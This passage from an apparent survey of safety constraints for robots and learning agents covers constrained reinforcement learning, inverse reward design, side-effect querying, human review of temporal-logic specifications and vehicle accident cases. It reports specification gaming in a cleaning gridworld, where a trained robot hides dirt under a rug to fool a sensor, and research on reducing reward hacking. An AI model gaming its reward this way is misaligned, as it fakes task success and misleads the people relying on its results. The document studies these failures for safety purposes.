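In the example, the agent chooses once between two actions. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the cost budget is 0. The simulator predicts a cost of 0 for both actions because its data contained no unsafe events. With penalty coefficient β, the safe action has a value of 0 in training and the unsafe action has a value of 1 − β × 0 = 1. The training software measures the real cost after each attempt and keeps raising β, but the agent picks the unsafe action however large β becomes.

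In this example, the simulator omits the event, but the software still measures the real cost. It would be worse if a person left the event out of the cost function itself. The measured cost would then also be 0, β would never rise, and the policy would appear to be within its budget.

A simulator that misses an event entirely is an extreme case, but milder errors in the same direction were common in Shmueli and Shperberg's experiments. They compared predicted and real costs in 18 runs, and the simulator underestimated the cost in 17.

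A designer who discovers an omission in a specification can add a constraint to cover it. Osei (2026) tries this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, using a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of which are dirty. The robot can vacuum up dirt and take it to a bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. It receives a reward for every cell that does not look dirty to a cheap sensor, so hiding dirt earns the same reward as removing it. After training on this reward alone, the robot hid two patches of dirt and took none to the bin.

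Osei then added a penalty of 1 for each patch the robot covered and another of 1 for finishing the run with dirt still on board. These penalties correspond to the two known ways of getting a good sensor reading without cleaning. The retrained robot covered no patches and took two of the four to the bin.

Osei proves that in this world, the rise in the sensor's score always equals the number of deliveries plus the total cost. A hard limit K on the cost would therefore guarantee that deliveries fall short of that rise by at most K. The proof works because dirt can disappear from the sensor's view only if the robot delivers it, covers it or keeps it on board. If the robot could also push dirt out through a door, the score would rise by 1 with no delivery and no cost, and the guarantee would fail. The guarantee depends on the designer having listed every exploit, an assumption this view rejects.

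The experiment is also weak evidence that the added costs work, even against known exploits. The retrained robot still had a cost of 1 because it finished with dirt on board. It had trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the improvement may not have come from the added costs. Osei used a single layout, and the reported scores are slightly inconsistent, since both robots finished with 23 although one score had risen by 2 and the other by 3.

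### How contracts deal with omissions

Economists have long studied incomplete contracts, which do not specify what should happen in every circumstance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recount that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield connected this work to AI in their 2019 paper, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Contracts are incomplete because people make mistakes, because some terms are hard to enforce, and because it is expensive to think through and draft every clause. A robot's owner has similar difficulties. She forgets about the vase, she cannot measure whether a visitor feels crowded, and she has no time to list everything in the house. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that legal and economic research should therefore help with misaligned machines.

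The comparison also suggests that, besides a better list, a machine needs a default for everything its specification leaves out. A cleaner whose contract does not mention the vase would not take this as permission to break it. Custom fills most such gaps, and a court can settle the rest. A robot halfway down a hallway cannot wait for a court, so its designer has to choose the default in advance. By default, a conventional filter allows anything it does not forbid. Inverse reward design and side-effect querying use more cautious defaults.

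### Inverse reward design

Inverse reward design treats the written reward as a clue from which the robot infers what the designer might have meant. In the version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass, and the robot also has a model of the training environment for which the designer wrote it. The method then works as follows:

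1. Work out how the robot would behave in the training environment under the written reward.
2. Take a candidate for the true reward, and calculate how good this behaviour would be according to the candidate.
3. Assign the candidate a higher probability if the behaviour scores well compared with the behaviour that other written rewards would have produced.
4. Draw a sample of candidates according to these probabilities.
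5. In a new environment, choose the plan with the best result under the least favourable candidate in the sample.

The assumption behind step 3 is that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β w·φ)

Here φ contains the average amount of each feature that the written reward produces in training, and β represents how competent the designer is. If the training environment has no lava, the lava entry in φ is zero, so the weight on lava has no effect on the result. The written reward provides no evidence about lava, even if the designer gave lava a weight of zero, so a heavy penalty for lava remains as plausible as it was before she wrote the reward.

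The three routes to the kitchen show why the method plans for the worst case. Suppose the owner has forbidden the rug but wrote her rules for a dry house. The robot treats it as equally likely that crossing the wet floor would bother her as much as a delay of 0, 2 or 5 seconds. The average is about 2.3 seconds, which brings the 9-second wet route to 11.3 seconds, less than the 12 seconds for the clear floor. A robot that planned for the average would therefore drive through the water. In the worst case the wet route counts as 14 seconds, so a cautious robot takes the clear floor.

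Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and a target, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. The researchers measured how often the robot entered a lava cell. When the robot had a separate feature for lava, it reliably avoided lava if it used inverse reward design, but often did not if it took the written reward literally.

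In a harder version, the robot had no such feature. It received 50 numbers describing each cell, and lava produced a different pattern from the other terrain. The method still helped when the designer had written her reward directly in terms of those numbers. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target. The robot can be cautious only if it can detect that something is unfamiliar, and the classifier had removed most of the evidence that lava was.

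The robot's candidates also have to include one close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the features were only each terrain's red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would come close. They also assume that designers' errors are not systematic, and they leave studies with real designers to future work. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the restriction on candidates. Its only assumption about the true reward is that the robot can approximately calculate how probable each candidate is.

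A filter could apply the same idea to constraints by dividing states into three groups instead of two. Some states would be forbidden, some would be allowed because they appeared in situations the owner had in mind, and the rest would be undecided. Somebody would then have to record those situations along with the rules. For example, if the owner wrote her rules in July, the robot would need a record that the hallway was dry then.

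### Asking about features of unknown status

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, take a more direct approach. They describe the world by features, such as the cleanliness of a carpet or the position of a box. The robot may change free features, must not change locked ones, and treats unknown ones as locked until the user says otherwise. In the three-route example, a robot that has been told nothing about the rug or the water takes the clear floor straight away and does no harm.

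This can make the robot slow or leave it with no route, so it may ask the user questions. Zhang and colleagues rule out asking about everything because it would be "unbearably tedious to the user". Instead, the robot first works out which questions could matter. In their example, it has to reach a switch, and there are four routes worth considering. The quickest crosses a carpet. The other three require opening the same door, and two of those also require moving a box. Another box and another door are not on any of these routes, so the robot never needs to ask about them.

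The robot then chooses the question by minimax regret. For each possible question, it finds the answers under which a different question would have helped most, and calculates how much time it would have lost by asking the first question instead. It asks the question with the smallest such loss.

Suppose the delivery robot may ask about either the rug or the wet floor. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that the owner refuses but would have agreed to the wet floor, and the robot takes 12 seconds instead of 9. If it asks about the wet floor, the worst case is that she refuses but would have agreed to the rug, and it takes 12 seconds instead of 8. Asking about the rug can lose at most 3 seconds and asking about the wet floor at most 4, so the robot asks about the rug. If she says no, it takes the clear floor.

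In their simulated navigation task, Zhang and colleagues found the best question much faster than with a more exhaustive search, and that question was much better than those chosen by the best earlier heuristic. The method assumes that the user always answers correctly and that the robot knows how its actions affect every feature. It also needs a list of features, and a robot whose list omits wetness cannot ask about a wet floor. The owner no longer has to remember every hazard, but somebody still has to think of every feature that could matter. This is easier, because that person doesn't need to know what each owner minds.

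### Whether cautious agents freeze

One objection is that a robot which avoids everything uncertain will do nothing, or will ask so many questions that it saves its owner no effort in carrying parcels. Every trip is new in some respect, such as the light or the position of a chair.

Some of the strongest support for this objection comes from people who favour caution. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, a person who wants the best guaranteed outcome should switch the robot off immediately, because it might otherwise destroy a great deal of something she never mentioned for a tiny gain in something she did mention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would steer around an unexpected pot of gold.

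How easily the robot freezes also depends on the reference point used in inverse reward design. Worst-case planning has to compare each plan with such a point because rewards have no natural zero. If the reference is the robot's starting state, the robot tends to stay there whenever it is very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered this desirable, but they got the best results in Lavaland by comparing plans with typical behaviour in training. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with baseline features as one way to make a policy risk-averse.

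Even for a robot that can safely stop, staying put can do harm, for example if it is carrying medicine or blocking a doorway.

### Putting a price on caution

The main reply to the objection is that a designer can weigh the benefits lost through caution against the harm it prevents. Suppose a delivery across an unfamiliar patch of floor is worth 10 if the patch is harmless and −2 if it is not, while staying put is worth 0. A robot that chooses the action with the best worst case stays put, because 0 is better than −2. A robot that minimises its greatest possible regret makes the delivery, because it could lose only 2 by going but miss out on 10 by staying. If the delivery were worth −50 on a harmful patch, the second robot would stay put as well.

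*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compared these two rules in tests where software learned a person's reward by asking questions. The policies that minimised the greatest regret did much better, partly because the tests scored policies by their regret, which only one of the rules is designed to reduce. The results still show that planning for the worst outcome gives up a lot of value that minimising the greatest regret can keep.

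The time a restriction adds can also help a robot decide whether to ask its owner to lift it. If the owner would let the robot cross the rug, permission would save 4 seconds per trip. That would not justify a 10-second interruption for one parcel, but over 20 trips a day it would save 80 seconds, and the owner only has to answer once.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, reduce the number of questions a robot asks when it does not know of any acceptable route. A robot could stay safe by not moving, so they require it either to find an acceptable way to reach its goal or to establish that there is none. The robot starts with an estimate of how likely the user is to permit each change.

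For example, the robot might have to open a door and then either cross a rug or move a chair. The owner has a 50% chance of permitting the door and a 60% chance of permitting each of the others. A robot that starts with the most likely permission asks about the rug or the chair first and needs 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the door first is better, because a refusal rules out both plans. The owner agrees half the time, and the robot then asks about the rug. She refuses in 40% of those cases, and it asks about the chair. The average is 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions. Their algorithm looks for questions that settle the most possibilities at once, and in their simulations it came close to the best possible sequence with much less computation.

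The robot can also limit how much it changes before a person checks the result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this avoids the immediate shutdown, provided the robot never wastes resources and the person names the attributes that currently matter most to her. Under those conditions, small enough improvements in the robot's objective make her better off, and she can choose new attributes before further changes stop helping her. This slows the robot down, because it must not change the world faster than she can respond.

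*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) lets the designer adjust how cautious an agent is. The method lowers the reward for an action when several estimates of its value differ or when the people who rated it disagree, and the designer sets how much each counts. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward, and competitive performance on tasks with a correct reward. But the raters were simulated, and the method assumes that rewards are most likely to be wrong where people disagree. If every rater forgot about the wet floor, their ratings would agree and would do little to make the agent more cautious there.

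Setting a penalty also means deciding how much harm is acceptable for a given gain in speed, which Ray and colleagues wanted constraints to avoid. Nobody has made that decision for a hazard nobody has thought of. The designer could still forbid known hazards outright and apply a penalty only to undecided states, where a rough estimate is better than assuming the harm is zero.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes another way to avoid both freezing and constant questions, which is to change the environment instead of the robot. In its example, a robot might dirty a rug by pushing a box over it. The owner could roll up the rug before the robot starts, so that the robot would not have to choose between crossing the rug and taking a longer route. But she would first have to realise that the robot might cross it.

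## Whether people can tell that a specification is wrong

An incomplete specification does much less damage if somebody notices the gap before the robot starts work. If the owner can see from reading her rules that they don't mention wet floors, then people can write constraints, provided they check them. If reviewers usually miss such gaps, there is a stronger case for a robot that is cautious about everything its rules leave out. Checking also matters when a robot learns constraints from demonstrations or takes them from a spoken instruction, since the owner may be the only person who can recognise that the result is wrong.

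Some researchers write or learn constraints in formal logic partly because they expect people to be able to read a logical formula, whereas nobody can read the weights of a neural network.

### Rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over time. Signal temporal logic (STL) deals with measured quantities such as distance and speed. One rule for the delivery robot could be

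G[0,60] (d ≥ 0.3)

where d is the robot's distance from the rug in metres. G stands for "globally" and means "at every moment in the interval", so the formula reads: "For the next 60 seconds, the robot stays at least 30 cm from the rug." If the designer writes F ("finally") instead of G, the robot only has to be 30 cm away at some moment in those 60 seconds. It could spend the rest of the minute on the rug.

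Linear temporal logic (LTL) has similar operators for facts that are either true or false at each step, such as whether a light is on. In both logics, designers can combine simple statements with "and", "or" and "if", and nest them, to express deadlines and sequences as well as prohibitions.

### An experiment with capture the flag

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann tested whether people can check such formulas. Most of their 62 participants were volunteers from the general public. To find experts, the researchers also emailed research groups in formal methods, the field that uses mathematics to specify and check systems.

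The participants judged specifications for a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each question showed the starting positions and an STL specification for the blue team's plans. There were three possible answers:

1. Every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
2. No plan can satisfy the specification.
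3. Some plans satisfy the specification and still lose.

The third case is the dangerous one, because the specification permits something its designer wanted to rule out. Participants first learned the rules and notation and practised with feedback. Each then answered 30 questions from a pool of 60 and earned more money for more correct answers.

Participants answered an average of 13.6 questions correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who chose the first answer every time would have scored about 50%.

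Siu and colleagues presented the specifications in three formats: raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants liked the English text best, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy, so the symbols were not the main difficulty. The complexity of the specification had no significant effect either, although the formulas were all fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

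Participants judged valid specifications much more accurately than specifications that allowed a loss. They were right more often than wrong about the valid ones, and the reverse was true for the others. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An owner could make the same mistake with her delivery robot by picturing it going round the rug to the kitchen, seeing that her rules allow this, and approving them without asking what else they allow.

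Participants were also almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The difference was statistically detectable but too small to be useful. People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28), but the 13 who rated themselves familiar with the subject were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. An engineering manager could therefore make little use of a reviewer's confidence in deciding which approvals need a second look.

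Siu and colleagues also reviewed the literature for evidence that such formulas are easy to interpret. Among papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, they found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three of these cited relevant work from the social sciences, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

### Asking people to construct examples

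If people approve a specification because they stop at the first good plan, making them explore more plans might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 people and a similar game. A blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. For each of ten specifications, participants chose one of two answers, that the agent would always win or that it could lose.

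A control group only had to answer whether the agent would always win or could lose. The other participants first had to draw trajectories that satisfied the specification. They had to draw three winning trajectories before answering that the agent would always win, or one losing trajectory before answering that it could lose. In one of these groups, software rejected any trajectory that broke the specification.

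| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| examples without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| examples with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the groups did not differ significantly. Drawing examples roughly doubled the time people spent on the task but brought no clear improvement. However, the groups were small, with only 13 to 15 people in each after Hurley and colleagues excluded those who had given up. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the true effect of examples with feedback could be anything from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16.

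The trajectories suggest why the exercise helped so little. Without feedback, 34% of them violated the specification they were meant to satisfy, which means many people had misread the rules. But people who read the rules correctly could still miss a flaw. When a specification allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn trajectories that satisfied it. If a specification permits many winning plans and one losing plan, a person can draw three winning trajectories without discovering the losing one.

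One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability similarly assumes the worst possible disturbance. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, are better at this than experts in logic.

### Comparing the two scores with guessing

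The rise from 45% to 65% does not mean that people did better in the second study, since random guessing scores about 33% with the first study's three answers and 50% with the second's two. The averages were about 12 and 15 percentage points above chance. If people knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, they knew about 18% in the first study and 30% in the second.

Even these adjusted figures are not directly comparable. The specifications in the second study were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols, and Hurley and colleagues left out the people who gave up. Participants in the first study also leaned towards approval rather than guessing evenly. Hurley and colleagues did not reproduce this bias, since they found no significant effect of validity on accuracy. Their design may have weakened it, because participants in two of the three groups had to draw three trajectories to approve a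 specification but only one to reject it.

### Errors among students and researchers

In both experiments, people had to work out the consequences of a specification. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the more basic skill of understanding what a formula means. The idea for the study came from a research talk on robot planning, where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL and the audience did not spot it.

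The researchers tested students in two years of a university logic course, along with 29 researchers who already had some experience with LTL. Most of the researchers worked at least partly in formal methods. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. These are the shares of answers that were wrong:

| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
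|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Suppose the owner wants her robot to stay off the rug and an engineer writes only "not on the rug". In LTL, a statement without a time operator applies only to the first moment, so a robot that starts beside the rug satisfies the formula even if it then drives across the rug.

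Other errors were harder to see. One question asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one step. Some participants wrote a formula meaning that the light is on at some point and off in every step after that, which also allows the light to turn on and off several times beforehand. Two formal methods researchers and fifteen students made this kind of error.

Many participants also misunderstood "until". In LTL, "red until blue" requires the blue light to come on eventually, but about half of the students in 2021 and nine of the eleven in 2022 overlooked this when they translated formulas into English. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a teaching program that draws on this research and gives learners practice suited to their misunderstandings.

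Greenman and colleagues also asked participants whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that these participants did better than those in their own experiment. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case except one, which involved sequences that broke the formula. This exception fits the tendency to approve, but it appeared in only one of the three rounds.

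### How far the experiments apply to real reviews

These studies don't measure how well an aircraft company reviews its specifications. The two STL experiments used small grids with stationary opponents, and the participants had just learned the game. An engineer who has worked on brakes for ten years might notice a missing case that a newcomer would not.

Few experts took part. Siu and colleagues had 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods, and Hurley and colleagues had 7 who rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5. Siu and colleagues also describe earlier studies by Vinter of people trained in Z, another formal specification language. In those studies, years of experience predicted accurate interpretation better than the type of training did, but even the experts sometimes relied on everyday intuitions instead of logic.

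In one respect, the experiments were easier than a real review, because the researchers told participants exactly what counted as losing. The owner of a delivery robot has to compare her rules with wishes she has never listed. Even in the writing task, Greenman and colleagues supplied the English sentence, and participants only had to translate it. None of the three studies tested whether people would notice that a specification failed to mention something they cared about, such as a vase.

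### Simulation, counterexamples and team review

Engineers can reply that before approving an important specification, they simulate the system, search for counterexamples and ask colleagues to check their work, rather than just reading it once, alone and without tools. Greenman and colleagues agree that their participants worked under unusual conditions, without a concrete application or software that could analyse a formula.

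Each of these aids has a weakness when the specification is wrong. A model checker, for instance, searches for a possible run of the system that violates the formula and reports any it finds as a counterexample. If the formula leaves out the vase, a run in which the robot smashes the vase doesn't violate the formula, so the checker doesn't report it. Greenman and colleagues make the same point about a system and a formula that share an error.

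Simulation is more useful here because the owner can see the robot hit the vase and can object to it, even if no rule forbids it. But the simulated house must contain the vase, and the robot must happen to go near it. Otherwise the owner may see only safe runs, as with the drone whose learned constraint missed the gate's lower edge.

Software could choose more revealing runs to show reviewers. Hurley and colleagues suggest varied trajectories that only just satisfy the specification, which STL makes possible because it can assign a number to how far a trajectory is from breaking a formula. For the rug rule, the software might show the robot passing 30 cm from the edge, and the owner could see that this is too close to the fringe. These trajectories would be less likely to reveal that the specification omits the vase, since they are close to the rug and the vase may be somewhere else. To notice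 omissions of that kind, a reviewer needs to see a wide range of permitted behaviour.

None of the three studies tested teams, but team review could help a great deal if reviewers make different mistakes. If each of five people independently had a 30% chance of noticing an omission, at least one would notice it 83% of the time. But people who share a habit of approving specifications, or who all pictured a dry floor, will tend to miss the same things.

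### Specifications drafted by language models

People made fewer errors reading formulas than writing them, which suggests that a machine could write the formula and a person could check it. Ye and Yin (2026) built such a system in *Feedback Makes Perfect*. A language model turns a request into STL, and the system translates the formula back into plain English without referring to the original request. The user compares this restatement with what they meant and either accepts it or explains what is wrong.

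In one example, a user asked to keep a blackout blind closed for the next five minutes. The model wrote F where it should have written G, so in the restatement the blind would be closed at some point in the next 300 seconds. The user replied that being closed for an instant was not enough, and the model changed F to G without the user having to look at a formula.

A user of Ye and Yin's system only has to decide whether a sentence matches what they meant. This is easier than the task Siu and colleagues set their participants, who also saw specifications in English but had to work out whether every permitted plan would win.

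Ye and Yin tested seven language models on 500 requirements for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes, with software simulating the user. The best model's first drafts were correct 89% of the time, and feedback raised its final acceptance rate to 99.2%. They then ran 280 sessions with real people, using 40 requirements for each model. People accepted a specification within ten rounds in 202 sessions. They did so in 3 of the weakest model's 40 sessions and in 154 of the four strongest models' 160.

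An accepted specification can still be wrong. Experts checked 634 specifications that the software had accepted and found 629 of them correct. They did not check the 202 that people accepted, so the audit doesn't show how often a person approves a bad formula. Ye and Yin simulated careless approval by making the software accept wrong drafts 10% of the time. With one of the weaker models, the share of correct results fell from 76% to 62.5%, even though the system reported success in 92% of cases. With the two stronger models tested, accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points, because they produced fewer wrong drafts.

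The method is good at catching differences between what the owner says and what the formula means, but it doesn't particularly help her with hazards she never mentions. If she asks only for a rule about the rug, the restatement will describe that rule correctly, and she may accept it without thinking of the vase.

Other researchers have looked for ways to make long or technical formulas easier to check. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes short explanations that link each part of a formula to the original request, and discusses pictures that show a formula on a timeline. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translated sections of a driving code, averaging 273 words each, into temporal logic. The researchers found it hard and slow to compare the formulas with the text, so they took a short sequence of events that each formula forbade and asked raters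 whether the driving code forbade it too. The formula passed if the raters agreed that it did.

This test is better at detecting when a formula forbids something the code allows than when it omits part of the code. A formula that leaves out half the code may still pass if the rest is right. To find omissions, raters would also have to judge sequences that the formula allows, which the researchers mention as a possible extension.

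Software engineers face the same problem with program specifications. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct, but also describes an automatic test for gaps. The test alters a program's correct outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects. Automatic checks found five faulty specifications that human labellers had missed. A robotics engineer could similarly shift a safe path at random and show the owner any altered path that her rules still allow, and she might see that one goes through the vase.

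Studies of people using AI tools to specify programs offer only indirect evidence. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated specifications written by a language model about as highly as the reference specifications. The model's specifications may have been good, but students who could not spot faults would have given similar ratings. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students completed 85.7% of their tasks with an AI tool's help. Those tasks came with tests that only a correct specification would pass, but a robot's owner has no such tests for what she wants.

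No one appears to have published an experiment that measured what people leave out when they write safety constraints for a robot, vehicle or aircraft. The participants who taught the coffee-serving robot gave examples instead of rules, and participants in the available studies of written formulas were told the intended meaning in advance. How often an owner or an engineer would forget the vase is therefore still unknown.

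## What failures and successes in vehicles and aircraft show

Accident reports give some evidence of what engineers leave out, because investigators compare what a machine did with what its designers had planned for. But these reports mostly cover failures, so this section starts with a constraint that has worked for more than ten years.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over the Arizona desert while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above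 the ground.

Auto GCAS is a safety filter in which the pilot plays the role of the task policy. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) reports that it uses a digital map of the terrain and the aircraft's position and velocity. The software predicts the aircraft's path and looks up the height of the ground along it. According to Edwards AFB, where the Air Force tested the system, the autopilot takes over at the instant the predicted path touches the terrain, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until it is clear. The prediction has to allow for the pull-up itself, because a diving aircraft keeps losing height while it recovers, just as the delivery robot keeps moving while it brakes.

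The designers ranked their requirements, and avoiding the ground came last. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the order as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". The FAA VAIL Project, which is building open-source versions of the system, explains the reasons in *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make flying more dangerous. If it cannot confirm that its orientation sensors are right, it switches itself off, because it might otherwise fly a healthy aircraft into the ground.
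2. **Do not interfere.** The system must leave the pilot alone unless a collision is imminent. Pilots turn off equipment that keeps interrupting them, and a needless pull-up can distract or disorient them.
3. **Avoid ground collisions.** The system acts only when it is sure that the danger is real and that acting will help.

This order is odd for a safety system, but it makes pilots more likely to leave the system on. A rule against flying below 500 feet would be shorter and easier to audit, but it would also stop fighter pilots from flying low on purpose. Because the rule prohibits too much, they would probably switch it off and lose the whole guarantee.

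The first requirement also depends on there being a pilot. When Auto GCAS switches itself off, the pilot is no worse off than without it, but a driverless car has nobody on board to take over. Lung and Carlson (2026) mention in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, froze and blocked other cars when a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights.

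The highest official count of saves comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system. Its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The Air Force once expected it to save only 10 lives over the F-16's remaining years of service, according to Air Combat Command. Before the system entered service, test pilots flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. In more than eight years with the system, the F-16 had no accidents of the kind it is meant to prevent, according to the FAA VAIL Project. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

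Several things made this constraint easy to state. Mountains don't move, so the engineers did not have to predict their motion. Few variables matter, and aircraft already measured them. No pilot wants to hit the ground, so the engineers did not have to weigh one person's wishes against another's. A fighter also climbs so well that a single escape manoeuvre is enough, whereas the FAA VAIL Project's designs for slower aircraft choose between at least three. Finally, the engineers limited Auto GCAS to preventing collisions with the ground, and a separate system handles other aircraft.

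### A formula for following distance

Cars share the road with people, so even a rule about keeping a safe distance depends on assumptions about what other drivers will do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, tried to make these assumptions explicit in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their method, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns common-sense rules of careful driving into formulas. It is meant to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash. The car could still be in one, because a car boxed in by traffic cannot escape a driver who swerves into it.

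For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst behaviour within stated limits. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_f. The rear car goes on accelerating at a until the response time is over, and then brakes at b_r, the least braking it commits to.

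Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, the acceleration is 2 m/s² and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels 10.25 m and speeds up to 21 m/s. The front car needs 25 m to stop. The rest depends on how hard the designer assumes the rear car will brake:

| | Rear braking of 4 m/s² | Rear braking of 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
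| Distance during the response time | 10.25 m | 10.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance from 21 m/s | 55.1 m | 36.75 m |
| Minus the front car's braking distance | 25 m | 25 m |
| Required gap | 40.4 m | 22 m |

The formula is exact, but changing one input, the braking rate a car can be relied on to achieve, nearly halves the answer. That rate cannot be derived mathematically. It depends on the car's tyres, its load, the weather and how abrupt a stop the designer is willing to put passengers through.

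Suppose the designer assumes that the rear car can brake at 6 m/s², but its worn tyres allow only 4. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 12 m/s (44 km/h), even though it kept the required distance. If the designer instead assumes 4 m/s² for every car, the required gap is longer and roads carry less traffic. With cars 5 m long, a lane at this speed has room for about 1,600 cars an hour at the longer gap, compared with 2,700 at the shorter one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulation to set the values, which is sensible because everyone else on the road also bears the risk.

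### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2019 report that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

This omission was in the assumptions about how people move, which the software used to predict collisions, not in the list of failure states. Nobody at Uber thought that hitting a pedestrian was acceptable if she was far enough from a crosswalk. But a rule against hitting people does little good if the software does not account for them walking into the vehicle's path. Engineers using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability would make the same mistake if they set the limits on a disturbance too low.

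The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 m away and travelling at about 43 mph (19 m/s). Moderate braking at 5 m/s² would have stopped it in 37 m. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier movements and restarted its prediction, so it did not recognize that she was crossing the road.

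The software recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also programmed the system to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, so that it would not brake hard for false alarms. It was probably already too late to avoid the crash, but braking during that second would have made the impact slower.

Uber's delay, like the second requirement for Auto GCAS, was meant to prevent needless interventions. The Air Force made Auto GCAS wait until the last moment when a recovery would still work, while Uber's system waited for a fixed time, whether or not the car could still stop afterwards.

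### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, but it ran her over and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

Pulling over is normally the right response to a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Cruise had designed its cars to pull over or stay put depending on the type of collision. In its recall report that November, the company said the software had mistaken this collision for a side impact and had therefore tried to leave the lane. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and the new software was meant to keep a car stationary in similar cases.

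The designers had treated pulling over as a safe fallback. Moving 6 m to the kerb does reduce the danger when nobody is under the car, but it seriously injures anyone who is. The specification also needed a condition that nobody is trapped, and a way to check it.

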